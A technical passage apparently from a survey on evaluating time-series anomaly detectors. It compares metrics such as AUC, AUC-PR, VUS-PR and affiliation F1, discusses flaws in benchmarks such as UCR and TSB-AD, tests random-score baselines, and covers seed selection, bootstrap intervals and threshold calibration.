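On SMD, Deep SVDD and the latent SDE have almost the same AUC (0.825 and 0.827), but their AUC-PRs are 0.253 and 0.409. Only about 4% of SMD's test points are anomalous, so AUC-PR is much more sensitive than AUC to normal points with very high scores, and Deep SVDD seems to produce more of these.

The order of two detectors can also reverse when the measure changes. On SMD, Deep SVDD has a higher AUC than Anomaly Transformer but a lower AUC-PR and F1. TimesNet likewise has a higher AUC than PCA on SMD, 0.863 against 0.806, but is worse on the other two measures. On SWaT, COPOD leads kNN by AUC and AUC-PR, but kNN has the higher F1. An operator who could find the best threshold would prefer kNN if F1 reflected how much missed anomalies and false alarms mattered to them.

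AUC-PR also depends on how the software draws the curve. A one-class SVM had the highest AUC-PR on WADI, at 0.277, but its best F1 was only 0.130. If AUC-PR is average precision, an F1 that low limits it to about 0.15. Perhaps the detector gave the same top score to a large block of data points, and the software joined the few resulting points on the curve with straight lines, which would add area that no real threshold can reach.

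### VUS and an alarm two points early

All three of these measures treat an alarm just outside the labelled anomaly as a plain false positive, however imprecise the label. VUS, the volume under the surface, gives partial credit for near misses. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, set out the calculation, which for VUS-PR goes as follows:

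1. Choose a buffer length b and a threshold. A flagged point inside the anomaly earns a credit of 1. A flagged point at a distance d from its edge, up to b, earns √(1 − d/2b), which falls from nearly 1 close to the edge to 0.71 at the end of the buffer.
2. Divide the total credit by the number of flagged points to get precision.
3. Divide the total credit by P_b to get recall, and multiply by the share of anomalies detected. P_b is the number of labelled points plus half the credit earned in the buffers.
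4. Repeat this for every threshold and take the area under the precision-recall curve.
5. Repeat everything for each b from 0 to a maximum L and average the areas.

The name refers to the surface formed by placing the curves for the different buffer lengths side by side. VUS-ROC uses the same credits but takes the area under the ROC curve, and it counts the uncredited part of each flagged point as a false positive.

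Suppose an anomaly covers points 11 to 14 and a detector flags points 9 to 12. The alarm has the right length but comes two points early.

| Buffer length b | Credit for point 9 | Credit for point 10 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With no buffer, two of the four flagged points are wrong and two of the four anomalous points are missed. With a buffer of four, the total credit is 1 + 1 + 0.94 + 0.87 = 3.80, so precision is 3.80/4 = 0.95. P_b is 4 + 1.80/2 = 4.90, so recall is 3.80/4.90 = 0.78. An alarm at exactly points 11 to 14 would have a precision and recall of 1 at every buffer length, so accurate timing still earns a higher VUS-PR.

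*LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that L is usually set to each series' estimated period on TSB-AD. A longer buffer gives credit for detections over more of the stream, including some made by chance. Sylligardos and colleagues found that random scores had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 on TSB-AD with no buffer and 0.16 with an L of 128.

AutoVUS, a proposed variant of VUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector by how much the detector gains over random scores. It assigns random scores a value of 0.04 at the same L. In one example, LOF responds only near the three labelled anomalies, while SAND, a clustering method, varies across the whole series and raises a false alarm. SAND scores slightly higher than LOF on AUC-PR, and the two are within 0.08 of each other on VUS-PR. On AutoVUS, LOF scores 0.605 and SAND scores 0.261.

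### Trivial anomalies and wrong labels

A better measure can't rescue bad data. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that the most popular benchmark datasets were so flawed that they created an illusion of progress. They identified four problems:

- Many anomalies are trivial, so that a single line of code finds nearly all of them.
- Some datasets contain unrealistically many anomalies.
- Some labels are wrong.
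- Anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, often because the machine ran until it failed. A detector that simply flags the last points then does well.

The thread *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, on the forum of the software company Numenta, is about Wu and Keogh's paper. One commenter accepts some of the paper's criticism but finds other arguments weak. The commenter quotes the claim that every benchmark examined seemed to have mislabelled data, which Wu and Keogh admitted might sound presumptuous. The labellers may have known things about the machines that the published readings don't show.

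The criticised datasets are still widely used. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses SMD, MSL, SMAP and PSM, along with MSDS, a set of cloud-server measurements. In MSDS, 72.2% of test points are anomalous, so flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.84. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) points to another problem. If a fault is visible in one channel by itself, a detector gains nothing from learning how the channels relate. COPOD's lead on WADI would fit this, since COPOD mainly looks for extreme values.

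Wu and Keogh's remedy was the UCR collection, in which each series has one anomaly. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that most of these anomalies are artificial and that real recordings usually contain several. They also found unlabeled regions in the UCR data that look anomalous. They disagree with Wu and Keogh about trivial anomalies, arguing that an easy anomaly is still informative if sophisticated detectors miss it.

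The TSB-AD benchmark contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, 870 with one variable and 200 with several. Four annotators inspected the data and removed series with inconsistent labels or other flaws. For example, they kept 28 of the 58 series in the NAB collection and 17 of the 58 in IOPS.

Liu and Paparrizos also ran several detectors to check the labels. A label passed if at least one detector could find the anomaly at some threshold without a false positive or a miss. When every detector failed, the researchers looked elsewhere in the series for patterns similar to the labeled anomaly, which would suggest that the label was wrong. They also tried to distinguish anomalies that were hard to detect from those that the data alone could not reveal.

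This removes many bad labels, but it may also favour the kinds of anomaly that existing detectors can find. The risk is greater for the univariate series taken from single channels of multivariate data, because Liu and Paparrizos first kept only the top 40% of these, ranked by the best score any detector achieved. High scores on TSB-AD may therefore overstate how well detectors would do on unselected data.

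### How TSB-AD ranks detectors

Liu and Paparrizos tested 40 detectors: 25 statistical methods, 10 neural networks and 5 foundation models. Deep SVDD is not among them. They tuned each detector on series separate from those used for evaluation, trying more than 450 variants in total. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the official lists have 48 univariate series for tuning and 350 for evaluation, plus 20 multivariate series for tuning and 180 for evaluation. The univariate lists leave out many series so that a few large collections don't dominate the average.

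The benchmark reports nine measures but ranks detectors by VUS-PR. Liu and Paparrizos chose it after scoring artificial predictions with each measure. VUS-ROC was higher for uniformly random scores (0.72) than for a near miss, an alarm that ended before the anomaly began (0.54). VUS-PR was higher for the near miss (0.13) than for the random scores (0.09). Affiliation F1, which measures the distance in time between alarms and anomalies, was between 0.93 and 1 for ten very different predictions, including some that missed the anomaly altogether. Small shifts of the labels in time also changed VUS-PR less than any other measure.

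These are average results for some of the univariate detectors. PA-F1 is F1 with point adjustment, and both F1 columns use the best threshold for each series.

| Detector | AUC | AUC-PR | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR | F1 | PA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA (PCA on windows) | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Series2Graph (graph of recurring patterns) | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
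| USAD | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sub-KNN (kNN on windows) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| CNN (convolutional forecaster) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| SR (unusual frequencies) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The top-ranked method depends on the measure. Sub-PCA, which researchers had long treated as a basic baseline, ranks first by VUS-PR, AUC-PR and F1. By AUC it is well behind Series2Graph and Sub-KNN, and by PA-F1, where SR ranks first, it is near the bottom of the full list.

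Anomaly Transformer came last by VUS-PR on both tracks. Its AUC was 0.50 on univariate and 0.52 on multivariate series, so its scores ranked points about as well as chance. Liu and Paparrizos had already tuned its window length and learning rate. It looks competitive only by PA-F1, where it ranks ahead of USAD on the univariate track.

On multivariate series, deep and simple methods scored the same. The CNN, a recurrent forecaster, OmniAnomaly and PCA all had a VUS-PR of 0.31. Large Transformers did worse than small convolutional or recurrent networks. Liu and Paparrizos concluded that neural networks do not have the general advantage researchers often credit them with, though they do better on isolated anomalous points and multivariate data.

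Averages over so many datasets hide large differences. Sub-PCA has a VUS-PR of 0.93 on Exathlon, which comes from a computing cluster, but only 0.03 on SED, which comes from a simulated engine disk. KShapeAD, which compares windows with typical shapes, scores 0.33 on Exathlon and 0.89 on SED. A user with one kind of machine would learn more from results on the most similar dataset than from the overall ranking.

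Some high values are also weak evidence of a detector's quality. On multivariate TAO, a set of ocean measurements, every detector scores at least 0.75, and even Anomaly Transformer gets 0.77. TAO has nearly 800 anomalies, most of them a single point long, in 10,000 points, or about one every 13 points. Buffers of only a few points on each side of an anomaly therefore cover much of the normal data, and almost any alarm earns credit. This is an extreme case of the weakness that Sylligardos and colleagues describe.

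*mTSBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers only multivariate data but has more of it than TSB-AD. It evaluates 24 detectors on 344 series from 19 datasets.

### Standings in late 2026

Deep detectors have since moved ahead on both tracks of TSB-AD. *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026) introduces the current leader and reruns many older detectors. The table compares the paper's VUS-PR values with those from 2024.

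| Detector | Multivariate, 2024 | Multivariate, 2026 | Univariate, 2024 | Univariate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | – | 0.52 | – | 0.62 |
| PaAno | – | 0.42 | – | 0.52 |
| USAD | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| TimesNet | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| CNN | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| PCA (Sub-PCA for univariate) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

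LEAP hides short patches of a window, predicts them from the rest, and uses the prediction error as part of its score. An autoencoder can copy an anomaly from its input to its output, but LEAP can't do this for the patches because they are hidden from it. LEAP also measures how far the window is from normal training windows in the network's feature space. PaAno, another 2026 detector, relies entirely on such distances. The leading detectors therefore combine a trained network with nearest-neighbour scoring, one of the oldest ideas in the field.

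The reruns also show that scores depend heavily on the implementation. TimesNet's multivariate score rose from 0.19 to 0.39, although its design did not change. As a result, PCA is far better than TimesNet on multivariate data in the 2024 figures but far worse in the 2026 figures. Moya-Mota and colleagues warn against reading small differences between published results as a ranking. Anomaly Transformer's ranking is more certain because two teams measured nearly the same low values.

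LEAP's lead depends partly on the measure. On univariate series, a version of PaAno that takes more account of the signal's amplitude has a higher AUC-PR than LEAP (0.551 against 0.541), but LEAP has the higher VUS-PR (0.619 against 0.584). This may be partly because one step in LEAP's scoring widens its peaks in time, and VUS-PR, unlike AUC-PR, gives credit for high scores just outside an anomaly.

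Even the leader, LEAP, does not find anomalies reliably. On the multivariate series, it has an AUC of 0.841 and an AUC-PR of 0.479, and its average F1 is 0.543 with the best threshold for each series. A detector would have about the same F1 if, for example, it missed 46% of anomalous points and 46% of the points it flagged were normal.

### Nine requirements for a metric

The comparisons so far use examples to choose between metrics. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (AISTATS 2026) instead defines nine properties that a metric should have and uses proofs to check 37 existing metrics against them. It covers only metrics computed from alarms after a threshold is set, so it leaves out AUC and VUS.

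Each property compares two sets of alarms that are mostly the same. An alarm here is an unbroken run of flagged points. In plain words, a metric should:

1. prefer detecting an anomaly to missing it
2. penalise repeated alarms within one anomaly
3. penalise extra false-positive points, if the number of alarms stays the same
4. prefer fewer false alarms
5. ignore when false alarms happen
6. prefer no false alarm to one, even if the detector with the false alarm flags more of an anomaly
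7. reward flagging more of an anomaly, if this adds no alarms
8. prefer an earlier first alarm
9. prefer flagged points that come earlier in an anomaly.

None of the 37 metrics has all nine properties, and none has even five. These are some of the common ones:

| Metric | Properties it satisfies |
|---|---|
| Precision | 5 |
| Recall | 1, 5, 7 |
| F1 | 1, 5, 7 |
| F1 with point adjustment | 1, 5, 6 |
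| Composite F1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Range-based F1 | 7 |
| Affiliation F1 | none |

No metric in the study satisfies the second or fourth property. F1, for example, counts points, not alarms, so it gives a better score to two one-point false alarms than to a single three-point one. An operator who has to investigate each alarm separately would prefer the single alarm.

But the table doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones, such as the way point-adjusted F1 favours random alarms. Precision and F1, for example, fail the third property only when a detector has no true positives, because both are then already zero and another false positive can't lower them.

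Some of the properties are also debatable. The study proposes LARM, a metric that satisfies all nine. Its total reward for detecting anomalies is always less than 1, while each false alarm subtracts at least 2. A detector that finds every fault in a year but raises one false alarm therefore scores below one that never raises an alarm, which scores zero. The study acknowledges that the sixth property is very strict. Its second metric, ALARM, lets users set how many false alarms one detected anomaly is worth, with a default of two.

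ALARM and VUS score the alarm at points 9 to 12 differently. VUS allows for slightly wrong labels and gives the early points most of a full credit. The formal study assumes that labels are correct, so nothing unusual can be visible before point 11, and an operator who checks at point 9 may dismiss the alarm as false. ALARM therefore gives an alarm that starts early and continues into the anomaly 1.5 times the penalty of an unrelated false alarm. Which treatment is better depends on how the labels were made. The start of a deliberate attack on a test plant like SWaT is known to the second, but the start of a slow mechanical fault is often a matter of judgement.

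## Random detectors reported as the best of many runs

Without point adjustment, a single run of random scores is usually easy to tell from a real detector. In *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), random scores had an average AUC of 0.505, compared with 0.873 for real detectors, and an average AUC-PR of 0.057, compared with 0.714. But single runs vary around these averages, and a researcher could make many runs and publish only the best. Lyu tested how well a no-skill detector could do this way. On the main dataset, the best of 41 random runs nearly matched the best real detector's AUC on 60% of series, but nearly matched its AUC-PR on only 8%.

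### Forty-one attempts per series

Lyu's main data are the 250 single-variable series of the UCR collection, each with one anomaly. The median series has 30,000 readings and the median anomaly has 101. For each series, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores that contain no information about where the anomaly is:

- independent random noise (10 sets)
- random walks, in which each score is the previous one plus a random step (10 sets)
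- a single spike at a random position (10 sets)
- regularly repeated spikes (10 sets)
- the same score everywhere (1 set)

The reference is the best result from six real detectors on the same series. Four of them (isolation forest, LOF, PCA and kNN) appear in earlier comparisons. The other two are Matrix Profile, which finds the window least like any other in the series, and a simple linear forecaster. Random scores "match" the real detectors on a series if the best of N attempts reaches at least 90% of the reference. For measures that need a threshold, both real and random scores use the best of 15 thresholds.

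Lyu applied 12 measures, including affiliation F1 and, as a control, point-adjusted F1. Affiliation F1 assigns each moment to the nearest labelled anomaly and compares the time between alarms and that anomaly with the time expected for a randomly placed alarm. These comparisons give a precision and a recall, and affiliation F1 is their harmonic mean. Precision and recall are both about 0.5 for one random alarm and 1 for a perfect match.

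The table gives the share of UCR series on which random scores matched the real detectors, for eight of the measures.

| Measure | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Median score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| PA%K, K = 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| PA%K, K = 20% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
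| AUC-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

With 41 attempts, random scores matched the real detectors' VUS-ROC but not their VUS-PR on 131 series. They never matched VUS-PR without also matching VUS-ROC. The same software package calculates both measures, and papers often report them together.

One precision-recall measure, range-AUC-PR, is an exception to the pattern, with matches on 52% of series. The constant score was the most effective random attempt on this measure, with a median of 0.51. That median could come from the same straight-line artefact as in the one-class SVM's AUC-PR on WADI, since the area under a line from the constant score's only operating point to a precision of 1 at zero recall is about 0.5.

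### Why affiliation F1 starts so high

Flagging every point gives an affiliation precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F1 is about 0.67, almost exactly the median for one random attempt. *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022), which introduced the measure, explains that a precision near 0.5 is no better than chance. This is hard to see in F1 because it combines precision with recall. In the paper's tests on SWaT, flagging nearly every point had an affiliation F1 of 0.69, higher than isolation forest's 0.64. *SimAD* (2024) constructs an example in which random scores beat a real prediction and proposes a corrected version of the measure.

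Affiliation F1 also penalizes bad timing very little when a series has only one anomaly. An alarm gets a precision of 0.9 if it is closer to the anomaly than 90% of random positions. In a series of 30,000 readings, that alarm can be about 1,500 readings away from an anomaly 101 readings long. One random alarm in ten lands this close, which fits the 11% in the table. Lyu also shifted correct detections in time and found that affiliation F1 barely fell even when the shift was four times the median anomaly length.

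With 41 attempts, random scores matched the real detectors on 98% of series under affiliation F1, compared with about 76% under point-adjusted F1, the measure affiliation F1 was meant to improve on.

### How a random score reaches an AUC of 0.9

If a series has a single anomalous point, a detector's AUC is the share of normal points that score lower than that point. With random scores, the anomalous point is equally likely to have any rank, so the AUC is close to uniform between 0 and 1. One run therefore has about a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9, and the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

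Now suppose there are 101 anomalous points with independent random scores. AUC is the average of 101 such shares, so with many normal points its standard deviation is about

1 / √(12 × 101) = 0.029

The best of ten attempts would typically have an AUC of about 0.54. An AUC of 0.9 would be 14 standard deviations above the mean, so independent noise has practically no chance of reaching it.

A random walk is more like the first case, because neighbouring scores rise and fall together. The walk typically moves about 10 times the size of a step over 101 steps, but about 170 times over 30,000 steps. All the points in the anomaly therefore have nearly the same rank, as if they were one point.

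Lyu's results fit this explanation. Random walks were the most effective generator for AUC, while independent noise was the most effective for affiliation F1. Only 10 of the 41 attempts are random walks, so ten attempts drawn from the pool contain about 2.4 of them on average. If each random walk has a 10% chance of success and nothing else ever succeeds, the expected results are close to the published ones:

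| Attempts | Random walks among them | Expected share of series with AUC above 0.9 | Lyu's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 22% | 25% |
| 41 | 10 | 65% | 60% |

The calculation is rough because it ignores the other generators and the anomaly's position in the series. But it explains why the best of ten matched on 25% of series rather than 65%.

Real detectors also tend to produce smooth scores, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. Their AUC on a series with one anomaly can therefore depend heavily on luck too.

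Lyu attributes the variation in AUC to extreme class imbalance as well as to the single segment. Imbalance alone wouldn't cause this variation, because 101 independent anomalous points would be just as rare and would give a stable AUC. The number of separate anomalies matters much more. The next table assumes a series with several anomalies of equal length and a random score that is nearly constant within each anomaly but independent between them.

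| Anomalies in the series | Standard deviation of AUC | Chance that one attempt exceeds 0.9 | Chance for the best of 10 | Chance for the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5% | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1% |

Many benchmark streams are near the top of this table. Huet and colleagues count two or three anomalies in each of the three NAB series they use, and 35 in SWaT.

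### Why AUC-PR resists

Random scores have an average AUC-PR close to the prevalence, which is only 0.34% in the median UCR series. Single runs can score higher, but a high AUC-PR requires the anomaly to be at the very top of the ranking.

For a single anomalous point, AUC-PR is one divided by its rank. If the point ranks 3,000th among 30,000, AUC is 0.90 but AUC-PR is 0.0003. The best real detector's median AUC-PR is 0.51. To reach 90% of that, a random detector would have to rank the point first or second, which has a 2 in 30,000 chance of happening in each run.

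A longer anomaly makes this only slightly easier. If 3,000 normal points outrank all 101 points of an anomaly, AUC is still 0.90 and AUC-PR is about 0.02. Lyu's medians for the best of 41 attempts are similar, at 0.90 and 0.03. For AUC-PR to reach 0.46, only about 50 normal points, or 0.17% of the series, could outrank the anomaly.

Random scores matched the real detectors on AUC-PR in 8% of series, mostly because the real detectors failed there. On the series where random scores matched them on AUC-PR, VUS-PR or range-based F1, the real detectors' median scores were only 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the measure. Where random scores matched them on AUC or affiliation F1, the real detectors scored 0.97 or higher, so stronger detectors would not change those results.

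### The other benchmarks

Lyu repeated the test on five other benchmarks. One of them, PSM, has only a single series, so it can't give a rate. These are the shares of series matched by the best of 41 attempts:

| Benchmark | Series | Median prevalence | Affiliation F1 | AUC | AUC-PR | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | 250 | 0.34% | 98% | 60% | 8% | 8% |
| SMAP | 40 | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% | 5% |
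| SMD | 28 | 3.3% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| MSL | 22 | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 5% | 9% |
| NAB | 52 | 10.0% | 60% | 60% | 13% | 25% |

With a single attempt, random scores matched no measure on more than 12% of the series in any benchmark, apart from the point-adjusted control.

Precision-recall measures generally resisted random scores. The main exception was NAB, where random scores matched VUS-PR on 25% of series and range-based F1 on 35%. This is probably partly because anomalies make up a larger share of its series. By the same calculation as before, an anomaly can reach an AUC-PR of about 0.46 if the number of normal points ranked above it is no more than half its length. If the anomaly fills 10% of a series, up to 5% of the series can rank above it, compared with 0.17% for a typical UCR series. The sample is also small, since 25% of NAB's 52 series is only 13.

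On SMD, random scores rarely matched the real detectors. Lyu attributes this to the real detectors being strongest there, but that can't fully explain the AUC results, because the median reference AUC on UCR is 0.99. The number of anomalies seems a better explanation. SMD's published totals imply about 12 anomalous segments per machine. If those segments were equally long, a random score's AUC would have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

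### How far the result carries

The study has one author, and its reference is six fairly simple detectors, none of them deep networks. Neither fact matters much for the AUC result, which follows from the arithmetic of a single anomaly and from a reference already close to the maximum. The result does depend on the UCR design of one anomaly per series.

The 90% criterion also favours random scores on measures where chance performance is already high. Chance alone gives an AUC of 0.5, which is half of a perfect score. If random scores had to achieve 90% of the real detectors' *improvement* over chance, they would need an AUC of about 0.94 on a typical UCR series, but their median best of 41 attempts is 0.90. This is consistent with Lyu's sensitivity check, in which raising the criterion to 95% of the reference reduced the number of series where random scores met it on VUS-ROC but not on VUS-PR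 from 131 to 54.

Lyu also chooses the best attempt separately for each series, which is more generous than most selective reporting. A researcher who runs a detector with ten random seeds would normally choose one seed for the entire benchmark. The average AUC of a random walk over 250 series has a standard deviation of only about 0.018, so the best of ten averages would be about 0.53, too low to be mistaken for a good detector's score. Choosing the best run can mislead much more on a dataset with one long stream, such as SWaT or WADI, or in a paper that shows results on a few selected series.

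### Selection with real detectors

A trained network's score on such a dataset can vary widely between runs. Koran, Hojjati and Armanfard (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, trained two published detectors on SWaT with 25 random seeds, changing nothing else. The F1 of MTAD-GAT, a network that models links between sensors and between time steps, ranged from below 0.3 to above 0.8. GDN, which did well in the tests by Kim and colleagues, had an F1 below 0.55 with three of the seeds. A paper that reported the result from the best seed for its own method and from a typical seed for its competitors could show a large improvement where none exists.

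There is little direct evidence of how often researchers choose the best of several seeds, but there is better evidence of a related practice in the detection of anomalous graphs, such as unusual molecules. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined the code of the UB-GOLD benchmark and 14 other projects. Eight of the 14 used test labels to choose settings or to decide which saved version of a network to report, and UB-GOLD's code did both. Choosing the saved version this way raised the average AUC of UB-GOLD's 12 detectors by 0.051 over using the final version. About half of this gain was linked to choosing and reporting on the same test graphs.

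*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that, for ordinary classifiers on tabular data, choosing the best seed raises AUC less when there is more test data. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.137 to AUC with 50 rows, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Readings in a time series are less independent than the rows in these tables, so a stream with 100,000 readings and three anomalies may behave more like one of Roth's smallest datasets than one of the largest.

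Researchers can also get extra attempts by varying the datasets and settings, not just the seed. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simple detectors on up to 400 tabular datasets at a time. Seeds hardly affected the rankings, but the choice of datasets and settings did. For a given competitive detector, trying at most eight random benchmark configurations was enough to find one where it came first. This did not work for consistently weak detectors.

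### Counting runs and anomalies

Lyu recommends reporting single-run scores or disclosing the number of runs. Reporting every run, or at least the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, is better still, as *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) suggests for image classifiers. The count should include runs with discarded window lengths and other settings, since each was another chance of a lucky result.

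Even a run that wasn't picked as the best of many needs a confidence interval for its AUC. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the test data with replacement and recalculates AUC perhaps 1,000 times. If it draws individual time points, it treats neighbouring points as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, measured the effect of this mistake in a veterinary setting with six blood test results per animal. They simulated data with a known AUC. When results from the same animal were clearly correlated, 95% intervals from resampling individual results contained the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole animals, with all their results, raised this to about 94%.

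For a stream, the equivalent is to resample whole anomalous segments and long blocks of normal data. This can give a much wider interval than treating points as independent. SWaT has about 54,000 anomalous points but only 35 anomalous segments. Suppose a detector's AUC varies between segments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the segments are equally long, and the normal data add no uncertainty. The 95% interval is then about ±0.07. Treating all 54,000 points as independent with the same spread would give ±0.002, and almost any difference between two detectors would look real.

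Resampling segments does not work when a series has only one anomaly, because every sample contains the same one. A single UCR series therefore can't provide a useful confidence interval for AUC, however many readings it has. A researcher can instead resample the 250 series in the whole collection.

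## Setting a threshold without labelled anomalies

Most F1 scores in the comparisons so far come from an oracle threshold, which requires the test labels. An operator usually has only normal data, or unlabelled data that are mostly normal. With these, the operator can control how often normal readings trigger an alarm, but can't tell what share of anomalies the detector will miss.

### Four rules and their assumptions

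The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a quantile of held-out normal scores, such as the 99th percentile for a false-positive rate of 1%. This assumes that the held-out data are all normal and that future normal scores will follow the same distribution. Unnoticed faults in the held-out data can make the threshold too high. If 2% of the held-out items are faults that score above every normal item, the 99th percentile falls in the middle of the faults' scores, and the detector will miss about half of all similar faults.

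Anomaly Transformer instead flags a preset share of points. This assumes that the user knows roughly how common anomalies are and that their share stays steady. *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)* (Smits, 2026) reports that the mTSBench benchmark applies a fixed 7.5% quantile to its detectors, although the share of anomalies in its 19 datasets ranges from 0.1% to 69.2%. A detector that flags the top 7.5% of points can't have a precision above 1.3% on the dataset with the fewest anomalies, or a recall above 11% on the one with the most, even if it ranks every point perfectly.

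A false-positive rate of 0.1% would take thousands of normal scores to set by quantile. An extreme-value fit extrapolates from fewer. The user picks a fairly high level t, such as the 95th percentile of the normal scores, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the highest scores exceed t. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which controls how heavy the tail is. If a share p of normal scores exceeds t, the threshold for a false-positive rate of q is

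threshold = t + (σ/ξ) × [(p/q)^ξ − 1]

or t + σ ln(p/q) when ξ is 0. The method rests on a theorem that, for most smooth distributions, the excesses over a level approach this form as the level rises. The user has to assume that t is already high enough, that the excesses are independent, and that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the highest score in the data.

The threshold depends strongly on the shape ξ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 normal scores exceed t and σ is 0.5. If we take ξ to be 0, the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is t + 1.96. If ξ is actually 0.2, that threshold gives a rate of 0.28%, nearly three times the target. An estimate of ξ from 50 excesses has a standard error of about 0.15, so an error of 0.2 would not be unusual.

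Conformal calibration turns each new score s into a p-value by ranking it among n calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α. This works for any score distribution, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that the new normal score and the calibration scores are equally likely to occur in any order. Under this assumption, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, averaged over calibration samples. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an α of 1% requires at least 99 scores.

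### Conformal ranks on Britain's electricity grid

*TRACE-C* (Faucher, 2026) ranks two-hour windows of data from Britain's electricity grid in this way, using six streams that include demand, wind generation and frequency. Neighbouring windows depend on each other and demand changes with the seasons, so Faucher does not claim that the windows are exchangeable. Faucher uses the p-values to order and select windows, not as probabilities that an alarm is genuine. To remove daily patterns, TRACE-C compares each reading with the 40 most recent ones from the same half-hour on the same type of day, weekday or weekend. The p-values were close to what exchangeable data would give. In 2020, 205 of 4,392 windows had a p-value of 0.05 or less, compared with an expected 220.

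Deciding which windows should trigger an alarm was harder. Faucher first applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms when there are many tests, but it selected no windows. For a single window out of 4,392 to pass at a 5% limit, its p-value has to be at most about 0.00001, and the smallest possible p-value was more than ten times that.

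TRACE-C then fell back on a rule that raises an alarm only if a window scores higher than every earlier one. This rule raised no alarms in 2020. The top-ranked window, which Faucher later matched to Storm Ellen, had a p-value of 0.0005, which implies that two earlier windows had scored at least as high. Each record score permanently raises the threshold for an alarm. Even with exchangeable data, the rule would have had about a 40% chance of raising no alarms that year.

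### Errors from a small calibration sample

Suppose a user wants a false-positive rate of 1% and sets the threshold at the largest of 100 independent scores from normal data. The true rate exceeds 1% if all 100 scores fall below the true 99th percentile. Each score has a 99% chance of doing so, so the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Conformal calibration does not remove this risk, because its guarantee holds only on average over many calibration samples, and the user has only one.

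| Calibration scores | Threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that FPR exceeds 1% | Chance that FPR exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Largest | 3.0% | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | Largest | 1.0% | 37% | 13% |
| 299 | Largest | 0.3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 1.0% | 46% | 0.5% |

With 1,000 scores, the true rate is still above 1% nearly half the time, but rarely by much. A user who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can set the threshold at the largest of 299 scores. This threshold is higher, so the detector misses more OOD items. In the earlier example with two normal distributions and an AUC of 0.95, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.33% reduces the share of OOD items caught from 50% to 35%.

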